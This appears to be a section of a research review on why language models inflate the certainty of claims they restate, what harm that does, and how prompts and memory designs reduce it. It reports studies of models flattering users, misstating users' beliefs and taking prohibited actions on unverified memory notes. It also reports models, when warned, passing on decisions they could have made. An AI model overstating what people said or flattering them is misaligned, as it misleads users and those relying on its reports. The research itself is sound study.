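The matched-pair design would work well for studying hedges. Researchers could have mem0 or Letta write notes from two conversations that are identical except that the user hedges a claim in one and states it flatly in the other. They could then count both the claims that change and the claims that are missing from the notes.

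## Why do models strengthen claims?

No experiment has yet established why language models strengthen claims when they restate them. Some suggested causes come from the task, such as pressure to be brief or to write in a newspaper style. Others come from training, which may reward models for sounding sure or for pleasing the user. Several of these causes could operate at once. Researchers have directly tested how brevity and prior belief affect restatements, but most evidence about training comes from models answering questions.

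### Saving words

A sentence usually still makes sense without its hedge, so hedges are easy to cut. If models drop them to save words, shorter restatements should inflate certainty more often, and the inflation should mostly disappear when the restatement is as long as the original.

Belem and colleagues tested whether shortening explains the inflation. They first fitted a regression that predicted inflation from the change in length, the similarity in meaning, the model and the task. Shorter rewrites were more likely to inflate certainty (a coefficient of −0.96 for relative length), but rewriting as news still increased inflation after controlling for the other factors (0.74). They then looked only at rewrites within one word of the original's length. In the news task, about 45% to 55% of these rewrites from several models still sounded more certain than the original.

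Brevity therefore explains part of the inflation. The second test doesn't completely rule out brevity as the cause of the rest, because a model can delete "may" and add an adjective in its place. But some rewrites strengthen a claim by swapping words, which doesn't shorten the text. In one of Belem and colleagues' examples, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves". In another, participants "perceived" that advertisements broke the industry's rules, and Claude wrote that they "identified" such advertisements, which implies that the participants were right.

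Pressure to shorten text by cutting hedges is more likely to come from the task, such as a one-sentence limit or a short memory note, than from training on people's ratings. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that raters tend to favour longer answers and that training amplifies this preference, so this training probably doesn't make models terse.

### Copying the style of a genre

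Models may have learned how news stories, medical reports and encyclopedia entries usually sound, and may write that way however certain the source is. Claude and Gemini often began their news rewrites with phrases such as "Scientists have", while GPT-5.4-nano, which changed certainty less often, mostly kept the researchers' "We find". The memory notes in which "I am working at Corvida" became "works at Corvida" also fit this explanation, since such notes are usually in the simple present.

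Genre is a weaker explanation for strengthened claims in paraphrases. Hyland's counts show that hedges are common in academic writing, so a model that copied academic style should keep them. Yet the models often strengthened scientific findings when asked only to paraphrase them. They also strengthened sentences from radiology reports, another genre with well-established ways of expressing doubt.

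Human science news doesn't lean heavily towards inflating certainty, judging by ratings collected by Wührl and colleagues and by Pei and Jurgens. A model that imitated the average science journalist would therefore be unlikely to inflate it much. Models may instead imitate a caricature of science journalism in which every study is a discovery, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Strengthening what the model already accepts

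A model trained on many confident statements that exercise improves mood might drop the "may" when summarizing a study that makes the claim tentatively. If this explanation is right, models should strengthen claims they would label true and weaken claims they would label false.

To test this explanation, Belem and colleagues asked the models about each scientific claim and combined the answers into a score for how strongly the models supported or opposed it. They then compared the score with the change in certainty when the model rewrote the claim. A clearly positive correlation would have supported the explanation, but Kendall's tau was about −0.1, close to zero.

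This is good evidence against prior belief as the main cause, at least for scientific findings. A weak effect is still possible, because errors in measuring either the model's belief or the change in certainty would pull the correlation towards zero. Published findings also tend to sound plausible, so the test may have included few claims that the models firmly rejected.

The result could be different for users' messages. A model might treat "I think the drug might be causing my headaches" as confirmed if headaches are a well-known side effect of the drug, but keep the "might" if the drug is invented. Researchers could test this with messages that differ only in the drug named.

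### Rewards for sounding sure

A base model is trained only to continue text. Developers usually then train it on example answers (instruction tuning), and after that on judgments about which of two answers is better (preference training). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict these judgments, and train the language model to earn high scores from it. If the judges dislike hedges, certainty inflation should rise after preference training.

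*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found an early sign, in question answering, that RLHF may lead models to express more certainty. Models were given 284 multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to express how certain they were. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base and instruction-tuned models generally used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, while RLHF models generally did the reverse.

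They also had an open reward model score answers to questions about capital cities. Plain answers averaged 4.03, answers with boosters 0.82, and answers with hedges −1.86. These scores favour deleting "might" over adding "definitely", and deleting the hedge is enough to inflate a claim when restating it.

The human judgments used to train that reward model showed a weaker version of the same bias. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so people seemed to dislike hedges more than they liked boosters. The difference in hedging is small and may partly reflect quality, since the hedged answers could also have been worse.

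Later evidence is mixed. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models favoured answers that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality. Developers also use LLM judges to label preference data. These judges can penalize hedges too, but *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* found that larger models were less sensitive to them.

In image captioning, training can instead encourage too much hedging, since a hedge helps a model avoid being marked wrong about what a picture shows. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, discourages this by multiplying the reward by

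exp(−0.1 × number of excess hedges)

where excess hedges are those beyond an allowance that grows with the caption's length. One excess hedge cuts the reward by about 10%, and five cut it by about 39%. The penalty is meant for captions. A developer who used it for summaries would punish a faithful summary of a very tentative message, because the formula doesn't consider how many hedges the source contained.

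Reward models may also encourage scope widening. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had people and reward models choose between a specific answer and a vaguer one. The reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time and chose the vague answer much more often than people did. A vague answer could still make broad generic claims without hedging, such as that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being".

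Other research measures confidence from a model's internal probabilities. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. Wrong answers that the model gave an average probability of at least 95% were 10 to 35 times as common in the tuned versions. Much of the increase remained when the researchers removed the chat formatting, so training itself contributed.

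A model's word probabilities show how strongly it favours particular words, not how certain those words sound. A model can give the word "might" a probability of 99%, so high probabilities alone are not evidence of certainty inflation.

None of these results shows that preference training causes inflation in restatement, as Belem and colleagues acknowledge. A hedge in an answer expresses the model's own doubt, and someone who asks for the capital of France may reasonably be annoyed by "I think it's Paris". A hedge in a restatement expresses someone else's doubt, so a reward model could penalize hedges in answers without penalizing them in restatements.

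An easy test would be to give reward models a user's message and two restatements that differ only in whether they keep the hedge. No published study appears to have done this.

### Pleasing the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user in ways that make its answers less accurate. Suppose a user writes, "I wonder if my manager is jealous of me." A sycophantic assistant might reply, "You've realized that your manager is jealous of you," which presents the user's guess as something they have discovered. The same assistant might soften "I think the argument was my fault" to "you worry that you may have played a part." If sycophancy is a cause, models should strengthen claims the user would like to be true and weaken unwelcome ones.

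Sycophancy can't explain certainty inflation in general, because models also strengthen radiology sentences and research findings when the user has expressed no opinion about them. It could still add to the problem in conversation.

Training may encourage models to strengthen claims. Bharadwaj and colleagues paired neutral replies to opinionated questions with flattering versions. Three models acting as judges preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models they tested preferred it at close to the human rate, so this bias depends on who or what supplies the preferences.

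In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) examined how models' agreement depends on the way users ask. The study gave 106 models everyday choices, such as what to name a cat, and allowed only "yes" or "no" answers. On average, models agreed with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 27 points more often than with "Luna is the better choice, right?" Of the 106 models, 103 agreed more often with the "maybe" wording.

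Models agreed more with users who sounded unsure than with users who asked for confirmation. But stating a decision also raised agreement. "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" increased it by an average of 24 points over the neutral question.

Parikh also tested four families of open models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into the final version. None of the base models showed a clear difference between "maybe?" and "right?", but all four final versions did, by 10 to 28 points. This shows that post-training can change how a model responds to a tentative user.

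Agreeing with a tentative suggestion isn't necessarily certainty inflation. A "yes" to "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" could mean only that Luna might be better. Parikh reduced this ambiguity by asking "I should go with Luna, maybe?" instead, and the gap shrank to about 21 points. The models never restated anything, so the test can't show whether a model would later write that the user had decided on Luna.

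### Missing how sure the speaker was

A model might also drop a hedge because it treats "might be" and "is" as equivalent. If so, replacing one with the other in a user's message should not change the model's answers.

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested how the way a claim is expressed affects whether 18 open models follow it. They expressed each of a set of false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 ways. After each statement, they asked the model whether the claim was true and whether the correct answer was true. They counted how often the model followed the statement instead of its prior knowledge, using only facts it had answered correctly without the statement.

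Weakly worded claims, such as "The capital of France might be London", were significantly less persuasive than the other wordings across the 18 models. Commands ("Remember that..."), emotional appeals and references to an authority such as Wikipedia were significantly more persuasive. So the hedges affected the models' answers, which is evidence against the idea that models simply don't detect them.

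The test is limited evidence here because it used only false claims and yes-or-no questions, and its largest model had about 30 billion parameters, well below the size of leading assistants. A model could also respond correctly to a hedge when answering a question but omit the hedge from a summary.

The belief tests in Suzgun and colleagues' KaBLE benchmark also suggest that models can usually handle the word "believes". The newer models had trouble with false beliefs mainly when they were the user's own.

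According to Nature Asia, the models tended to correct the user's belief instead of acknowledging it. This fails to report what the user thinks, but it doesn't make the claim stronger. The same habit could inflate a true belief if the model checked the claim, found it correct and dropped "I think". If so, inflation should depend on whether the model accepts the claim as true, but Belem and colleagues found no such pattern for scientific findings.

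Models can also judge a claim differently when it is attributed to a speaker. In *From Fact to Judgment*, Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) asked models either whether a statement was correct or whether the speaker who made it was correct. Switching to the question about the speaker changed performance by an average of 9.24%. GPT-4o mini became more agreeable, while Llama 8B Instruct became too critical. This is a good reason not to assume that models inflate the certainty of users' remarks as often as they inflate that of documents.

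### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would give the same restatement task to versions of one model from different stages of training. Olmo 3, a family of open models, already has suitable versions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) used 13 of them, including the base model and versions saved after instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Six others went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

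Each version of the model would restate the same few hundred messages, with each claim appearing in both a hedged and an unhedged form. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so every version should get the same worked examples in the same plain format. The tuned versions should also do the task in their usual chat format, to show how much the format matters. Researchers would need to count word-for-word copies separately, since a base model that copies a message keeps every hedge without restating anything.

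Training models through a single sequence of stages can't fully isolate the effect of one stage, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addressed this by training models along five paths, some of which skipped a stage or reversed the order of the last two. The same design would show whether preference training increases certainty inflation by itself or only after particular earlier training.

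The messages and instructions should also vary, so that the other explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Saving words | The word limit | Inflation falls when the model has more room |
| Genre | The requested style, at a fixed length | Inflation depends on the style |
| Prior belief | Claims the model accepts, rejects or can't know | The model mainly strengthens the claims it accepts |
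| Preference training | The stage of training | Inflation rises after preference training |
| Sycophancy | Whether the claim is welcome to the user | Welcome claims become stronger and unwelcome ones weaker |
| Missing the hedge | Whether the model can say how sure the speaker sounded | Inflation is concentrated where it gets this wrong |

For the last row, researchers would ask the model in a separate conversation how certain the user was, so that the question didn't draw its attention to the hedge when it paraphrased. If the model correctly answers that the user was unsure but still writes "the drug is causing the headaches", it can recognize the doubt but leaves it out when writing. If the base model inflates hedged messages as often as the finished assistant does, preference training can't be the main cause.

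## When does a stronger restatement do harm, and when is it justified?

A stronger restatement does harm when it leads someone to a worse decision than the original would have, so whether it does harm depends on the decision. A hypothetical user might take "the drug might be causing your headaches" to mean a 40% chance and "the drug is causing your headaches" to mean 95%. She would phone her doctor at either figure, so losing the hedge doesn't affect that decision. But if she would stop taking the drug once she was 80% sure, the stronger wording would make her stop.

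A weaker restatement can do the same kind of harm. If a doctor firmly told a user to stop taking a drug and the assistant writes that the doctor "suggested she might stop", the user may keep taking it.

Several experiments have tested how model-written text affects people's memories, beliefs and choices. Most changed the facts or tone of the text. The experiments described here that changed how certain the text sounded used a model's answers to questions, so they are only indirect evidence about restatements of what a user said.

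### Misleading summaries and memory

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026), people watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later read an AI-generated summary of it. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the design. The 25-second animation showed either a stop sign or a yield sign at the junction. Between 24 and 48 hours after watching it, participants read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video.

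The analysis included 328 people. Those who had read the right sign chose correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who had read the wrong one, slightly worse than guessing. Participants still remembered other details well, and 96.6% of answers about whether it was day or night were correct.

The researchers themselves had put the wrong sign into the summaries, so the result shows how such an error affects readers but not how often models make it. In a separate test, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 20 summaries of the clips, and 19 of them did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

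The 39-point gap probably overstates how much memory the wrong summaries erased. Everyone read a summary, so the gap combines the harm from the wrong ones with the help from the right ones. Some participants may also have missed the sign and answered from the summary. How much memory was erased matters to psychologists, but much less to someone reading a recap of an old conversation. If she has forgotten how sure she was, she will probably rely on the recap too.

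An older experiment is closer to certainty inflation because it changed the strength of a single word. In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. People estimated higher speeds when the question used "smashed" instead of a milder verb such as "hit". A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were more likely to remember broken glass, although the film showed none. The parallel is loose because the stronger verb made the crash sound more violent rather than more certain.

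Loftus and two colleagues later found that misleading information had a larger effect when given just before a memory test than when given immediately after the event. Inaccurate recaps may pose a similar risk, because people often read recaps just before they act on them.

Not every experiment finds that a misleading summary alone changes memory. In one described in PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, people who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than the control group, but the difference could have been chance. People who discussed the material with a misleading chatbot had the most false memories. Participants could answer "unsure", whereas Sim and colleagues made theirs choose between two signs, which may partly explain why the results differ.

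*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) found that a chatbot that asked witnesses misleading questions produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition. An overstated reflective summary in a live chat might therefore affect memory more than the same sentence in a written recap, although the user would have a better chance to object in the chat.

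A user may remember her own words more easily than a stranger's accident, and she can often scroll back to check them. But Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) found in *The AI Memory Gap* that users misremember what they created with AI and what they created without it. A user could therefore come to think the assistant's "is causing" was her own phrase.

Feeling sure of what happened may not protect a user from accepting a model's overstatement. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) had people watch a short robbery video and write witness statements with GPT. Among those using the default version, people who believed they understood the event more clearly were more likely to trust what GPT wrote.

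### Confident wording and belief

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed participants explanations of a model's answers, written at three levels of confidence and three lengths. More confident wording made participants more confident in the answers, whichever model had produced them.

Longer explanations also raised people's confidence without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured that ability with the AUC, which here is the chance that a participant is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC averaged 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for ones that contained only the expression of uncertainty. So an assistant that expands a user's one-line suspicion into a polished paragraph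 could make the suspicion more convincing even if the paragraph keeps the "might".

In a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. This suggests that readers consider whose doubt a hedge expresses, which is a reason for a restatement to keep "my doctor said" as well as "might".

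Both experiments concern a model's doubt about its own answers. Overstating a user's certainty could have a smaller effect, especially if the restatement clearly attributes the claim to the user. Readers may discount the user's certainty because users can be wrong about side effects.

Believing a claim is also different from acting on it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. A user may believe the drug is causing her headaches and still call her doctor before she stops taking it.

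Other experiments varied whether the text was correct. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave AI explanations to 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones didn't significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. This shows the harm false content can do, but not what happens when a model only removes a hedge.

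### Review summaries and the wish to buy

A summary can also change what people say they would do. In an experiment at the University of California San Diego, 70 people read either original product reviews or model-written summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading an original review.

This experiment varied sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the text was. The researchers chose summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. Models changed the sentiment in only 26.5% of cases overall, so the 32-point gap shows what a badly distorted summary can do, not what a typical one does. An academic reviewer of the paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), called the decision-making experiment a pilot study.

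The university's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, says customers are "32% more likely to buy a product" after reading a chatbot's summary. This overstates the finding by applying a result from 70 people and a set of hand-picked reviews to customers in general, which is scope widening. It also understates the size of the effect, because a rise from 52% to 84% is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%.

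### Do people become surer when an assistant agrees with them?

Two studies suggest that agreement makes people surer of their own views. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Participants who dealt with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Rathje et al. (2025) found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot about political topics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

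In both studies the chatbots took the user's side, which goes beyond restating what she said. A restatement could have a similar effect if the user mistakes it for a second opinion. Suppose she writes "I wonder if the drug is causing my headaches" and the assistant replies "So the drug is causing your headaches." The assistant has no new evidence, but she may think it has confirmed her guess.

Chat logs alone can't show whether this happens because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out, they leave users' beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. Moore and colleagues' logs have the same limitation. An experiment could ask users how likely their claim is to be true, randomly show them either a faithful or an inflated restatement, and then ask again.

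### The case for dropping hedges

An assistant that preserved every "maybe" would be tiresome to read and sometimes less accurate. There are four good arguments for dropping hedges, but none justifies changing "might be causing" to "is causing" in the message about the headaches.

**Many hedges are only polite.** If the user writes "I was wondering if you could maybe help me write to my doctor", the assistant can record that she asked for help with a letter. The doctor's "might" is different because it is part of a claim about the cause, and the assistant can't tell whether the doctor was only softening bad news.

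**Readers want short texts,** but a restatement can be short without sounding more certain. The user's sentence about her doctor has 17 words. "Doctor: new drug may be causing headaches when breakfast is skipped" has 11, and keeps the source, the doubt and the limit on scope. Changing "may be causing" to "is causing" would save one more word. An assistant can also merge redundant hedges if the degree of doubt stays the same, for example by shortening "I think it might possibly be the drug" to "it might be the drug".

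**The user may ask for firmer prose.** The assistant can make a nervous letter more direct without making it more certain. For example, "I'm sorry to bother you, but I was just wondering whether the drug might be causing my headaches" could become "Could the drug be causing my headaches?" The user can choose to go further and write "I'm sure it's the drug". But if she asks the assistant to write "my doctor said it's the drug", the assistant should point out that this differs from what she reported.

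A request for firm wording also isn't good evidence that the user has changed her mind. She may still be unsure what causes her headaches but want a letter that gets her an early appointment. If the assistant then stores "user is certain that the drug causes her headaches", it is recording the letter's wording as her belief.

**Too many hedges hide what is well supported.** Suppose a user knows that she gets headaches when she skips breakfast and is unsure only of the cause. "The user may get headaches, possibly when skipping breakfast" makes her sound unsure of her own symptoms. This is certainty deflation, and it is also unfaithful to what she said. Hedging every sentence also makes it hard for readers to find the uncertainty that matters. *U-Lens* (2026) notes that people reading a long answer still have to decide which of its uncertain parts deserve their attention.

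### How the purpose changes the standard

When an assistant writes something *for* the user, such as a letter or a post, the text should express as much certainty as she wants. She can change it before sending it, and she is responsible for what it says. The assistant should still tell her if an edit strengthens a claim, since someone who asked only for a grammar check may not look for a missing "perhaps".

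The standard is higher when the assistant tells someone else what the user said. A doctor who reads "patient says the drug is causing her headaches" may change the prescription without asking about other possible causes. The user may never see the report, and the doctor can't tell that it is wrong without asking her.

Keeping the right words may not be enough here. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026) describes a three-month trial in which an older adult and a remote family member received AI summaries of sensor data. Even technically accurate summaries could misrepresent the older person's life, and factual errors weren't the main source of problems. The trial involved only one pair, but it supports letting people see, and where possible correct, what an assistant says about them.

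A stored record needs the most care because the memory writer can't know what someone will use it for. The "might" in the note about the headaches hardly matters when the user wants a recipe, but it matters a great deal when she is preparing for a medical appointment. In the experiments in *Manufactured Confidence*, models also acted far more readily on unhedged notes than on hedged ones. Kwon recommends that memory products preserve the tentativeness of what users said.

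The harm also depends heavily on how likely users are to correct an overstatement. Suppose an assistant overstates 20 of every 100 claims, both in its replies and in its stored notes. If users correct 60% of the overstatements in replies, 8 remain. If they rarely read the notes and correct only 5% of the overstatements there, 19 remain, and each can affect many later conversations. These percentages are again invented, and real users may correct far fewer of the overstatements in replies.

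| Restatement | Who could catch an overstatement | What it most needs to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective summary in a chat | The user, straight away | The user's doubt |
| Letter or post in the user's name | The user, if she rereads it | The certainty she wants to express, and other people's claims as they made them |
| Report about the user to someone else | Often nobody, unless the user sees it | Hedges, sources and limits on scope |
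| Stored memory | Usually nobody | Hedges, sources, limits on scope and the date |

The stakes can matter more than this order. An overstated reply that persuades someone to stop taking an important medicine is worse than a stored note that overstates her love of jazz. Accuracy matters most when a mistake would do serious harm and nobody is likely to notice it in time, as with medical notes, witness statements and records of what someone has agreed to do.

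## Can instructions and system design keep the original certainty?

Instructions and system design can help models preserve the original level of certainty, but none of the remedies described here preserves it fully. The evidence comes from rewritten research findings, summaries of abstracts, and memory notes that models wrote or read in mostly invented situations, so it applies only indirectly to an assistant's live replies.

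### Asking for certainty by name

Belem and colleagues added three sentences, one after another, to their prompts for paraphrasing scientific findings and rewriting them as news. The first asked the model to preserve the meaning of the text, the second told it not to hallucinate, and the third was "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three sentences, the average CD of the five models fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

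The first two sentences reduced inflation and deflation in about the same proportion. The third brought the inflation-to-deflation ratio close to 1 or below it. In news, the models strengthened 39.7% of findings and weakened 24.6% without the added sentences. With them, both figures fell to roughly 21%, so about four in ten rewrites still changed the scientists' certainty.

The instruction may work somewhat better than these figures suggest. The paraphrase prompt still told the models not to copy phrases from the original, which makes hedges harder to keep. The judge also flags some changes where there are none, so even a perfect model wouldn't get a CD of zero.

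### Asking for accuracy

A general request for accuracy can backfire. Peters and Chin-Yee compared a plain request for a summary with two other prompts. One included "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had improved accuracy in earlier research. The other included "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". The table shows how many of the 80 narrow medical abstracts became broad in the summaries of four newer models.

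| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

Overall, the step-by-step prompt had no significant effect, while the accuracy prompt multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The accuracy prompt's effect varied widely by model. DeepSeek broadened more than twice as many abstracts with it, whereas Claude broadened fewer.

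Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively compare this to how people told not to think of a pink elephant can't stop thinking of one. More simply, the prompt never explains what counts as an inaccuracy, so it gives a model no reason to treat a missing dose as one. That could explain why the prompt didn't help, but not why it made most models worse.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Belem and colleagues named the property they wanted to keep and measured certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee asked for accuracy in general and measured scope. A summary can keep every "may" and still broaden a claim by leaving out the patient group. Llama 3.3 was the only model in both prompt experiments. Belem and colleagues' closest match to the accuracy prompt was "Do not hallucinate", which didn't increase certainty distortion. To find out whether the results conflict, researchers would have to test both sets of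 instructions on the same abstracts and score both certainty and scope.

To preserve a finding's scope, a user could ask the model to keep the patient group, dose and time period, though neither study tested this. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers automatically add an instruction to report results in the past tense. They didn't test that either, and it wouldn't restore a dose that the summary left out.

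### Instructions for memory writers

Panthi and colleagues told memory writers to preserve the speaker's tense and aspect, including the difference between "am working" and "work". In the same instruction, they told the writers to turn relative times into dates and never to add words like "currently". The table shows how often each writer changed statements such as "I am working at Corvida" to the simple present.

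| Memory writer | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.0% | 52.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 56.7% | 46.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.6% | 38.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 59.4% | 100% |

The small changes for GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS could be due to chance, but OLMo clearly got worse. With the instruction, it changed 52 statements that it had kept without it, and it kept none that it had previously changed. The ban on "currently" or the demand for dates may have caused this, but the experiment didn't test the instruction's three parts separately. A developer can't assume an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

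Zhan and colleagues got a larger improvement by asking memory writers to preserve the source. When writers were required to store a marked claim that the user hadn't endorsed, they gave it too much authority in 55.8% of cases. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement cut that to 9.9%. The writers stored almost as many claims as before (82.5% compared with 83.5%), so the improvement didn't come from leaving claims out. But memory writers in real products aren't given marked claims, and the test doesn't show how well the instruction works without the marking.

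*Manufactured Confidence* describes a similar instruction to keep hedges, sources and signs of how recent a remark is. The instruction reduced wrong grants of access from 45% to 10% and raised the share of requests that the model passed on for someone else to decide from 35% to 70%. Because such an instruction could make a writer hedge everything, Kwon also tried it on firm statements from authoritative sources. The resulting notes stayed firm, and the model acted on them correctly. The test was small, and the writer still dropped the tentative wording from some remarks.

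### Keeping the user's words

Storing a user's exact message avoids a bad restatement, but a later model still has to interpret the message. When Kwon stored remarks about Alice's promotion word for word, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not wrongly grant any of the requests. The other four models wrongly granted 72%, the same share as with mem0's rewritten notes. Kwon concludes that the exact words preserved a casual hedge, but only Sonnet detected it.

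Panthi and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash store 120 facts in two ways, as free text and as a record with fields for the user's words, a short version of the fact, the grammatical form and the date. In the free text, the model changed 99 of the 120 "am working" statements to the simple present, but it kept the user's words in every record.

They then tested whether GLM-5.2 would use a stored detail without asking the user to confirm it. Each pair of notes came from two matching statements, such as "I work" and "I am working".

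| What GLM-5.2 read | Pairs where it used only the "work" detail | Pairs where it used only the "am working" detail |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text notes | 23 | 19 |
| Four-field records | 113 | 18 |
| The user's own sentences | 75 | 15 |

The records restored a difference that the free text had almost erased. The difference was larger than with the user's own sentences, perhaps because a field that names the grammatical form draws attention to it. Gemini 3 Flash also distinguished the two forms more often with records. But using records instead of free text didn't significantly improve how well its decisions matched those it made on the original sentences.

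A note can also link to the original message. In *Agent Zero Memory*, Zhu and Wu (2026) describe a system from their company, Zero Labs, that saves each item with its origin, its time and a pointer to the evidence. The model reads a short description first and opens the original if it needs more detail. Its answers may cite only items it has opened.

Zhu and Wu say that this rule structurally excludes fabrication. That claim is too strong, because a model could open a message that says "might be causing", cite it correctly and still write "is causing". Their system scored 95.6% and 93.6% on two tests of long-term memory, but those scores don't show whether it kept users' hedges.

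### Labels and probabilities

Naming the source in a note's wording does little to restrain later models. Zhan and colleagues got much better results by storing a separate label for what the source had the authority to support. Seven models used unendorsed claims to take prohibited actions at these rates:

| Note | Without a label | With a correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Source left out of the wording | 50.3% | 5.8% |
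| Source included in the wording | 40.5% | 2.7% |

The models completed about 54% of the permitted tasks with labels and about 49% with an unlabelled note that left out the source, so the labels didn't make them refuse everything. A general warning that memory might be unreliable was much less useful because it reduced prohibited actions to 26.2% but also permitted ones to 26.1%.

The researchers supplied those labels, but software can also produce them. In a test of the whole process, a model picked the message that best supported each note, and the software labeled the note by whether the user, the assistant or a tool had written that message. Prohibited actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and completed tasks barely changed, from 139 to 140. The labels couldn't help with facts that the memory writer had left out.

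These labels protect against treating a document's claim as the user's, but they don't measure certainty. "My doctor said the new drug might be causing my headaches" is a user message, so it would get the label with the most authority, and a note that dropped both the doctor and the "might" could keep it. A badly filled field can also mislead. When Graphiti's notes about ongoing situations included "valid until: not set", all three models that Panthi and colleagues tested became more confident that the facts still held.

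Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, propose storing several possible conclusions, each with its own probability. A system could then keep both the drug and the missed breakfasts as possible causes of the headaches. When new evidence supports a conclusion, its probability p becomes

new p = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99

where Δ is the strength of the new evidence, from 0 to 1.

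This keeps alternatives visible, but repetition could still inflate certainty. Suppose the system gives the drug a probability of 0.40, and the user mentions the same suspicion in four more conversations. If each mention counts as evidence with a strength of 0.3, the probability rises to 0.86, even if she says "might" every time. A system for recording users' beliefs would have to distinguish new evidence from repetition, and the user's certainty from the model's estimate of the truth.

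### Warnings and second sources

Models respond very differently to a warning added to a note. Kwon gave five models a note stating Alice's clearance, sometimes with a tag saying that nobody had verified it. The tag should have stopped models from granting access when the note was wrong, but when the note was right, they should still have made the decision themselves instead of passing it on.

| Model | Wrong grants, no tag | Wrong grants, with tag | Correct note, with tag: decisions passed on |
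|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The tag did nothing to stop wrong grants by GPT-4o mini and Qwen. It helped the two Claude models, but made them pass on many decisions they could have made correctly. Kwon suggests that models can ignore a tag placed beside a confident statement, but that doubt within the claim itself ("Alice is probably an admin") is harder to separate from it.

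A stronger version told the models not to trust the note and to pass on any decision that depended on it. All five then stopped granting access wrongly, but they also passed on every decision even when the note was correct. This largely follows from the instruction, because the note was their only source for Alice's clearance.

Kwon then also gave three of the models an official directory. They made every decision correctly and passed none on. Even a plain note without a warning didn't mislead them. The directory was always right, so the test doesn't cover cases where both sources are out of date.

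A second source helps verify facts such as access rights, but not what a user believes. An assistant needs her original message or has to ask her to check that.

### Checking before using a restatement

An assistant could compare each restatement with the original before showing or storing it. Belem and colleagues propose using a checker to reject drafts that change the certainty, or to choose the best of several drafts, but they didn't test either method.

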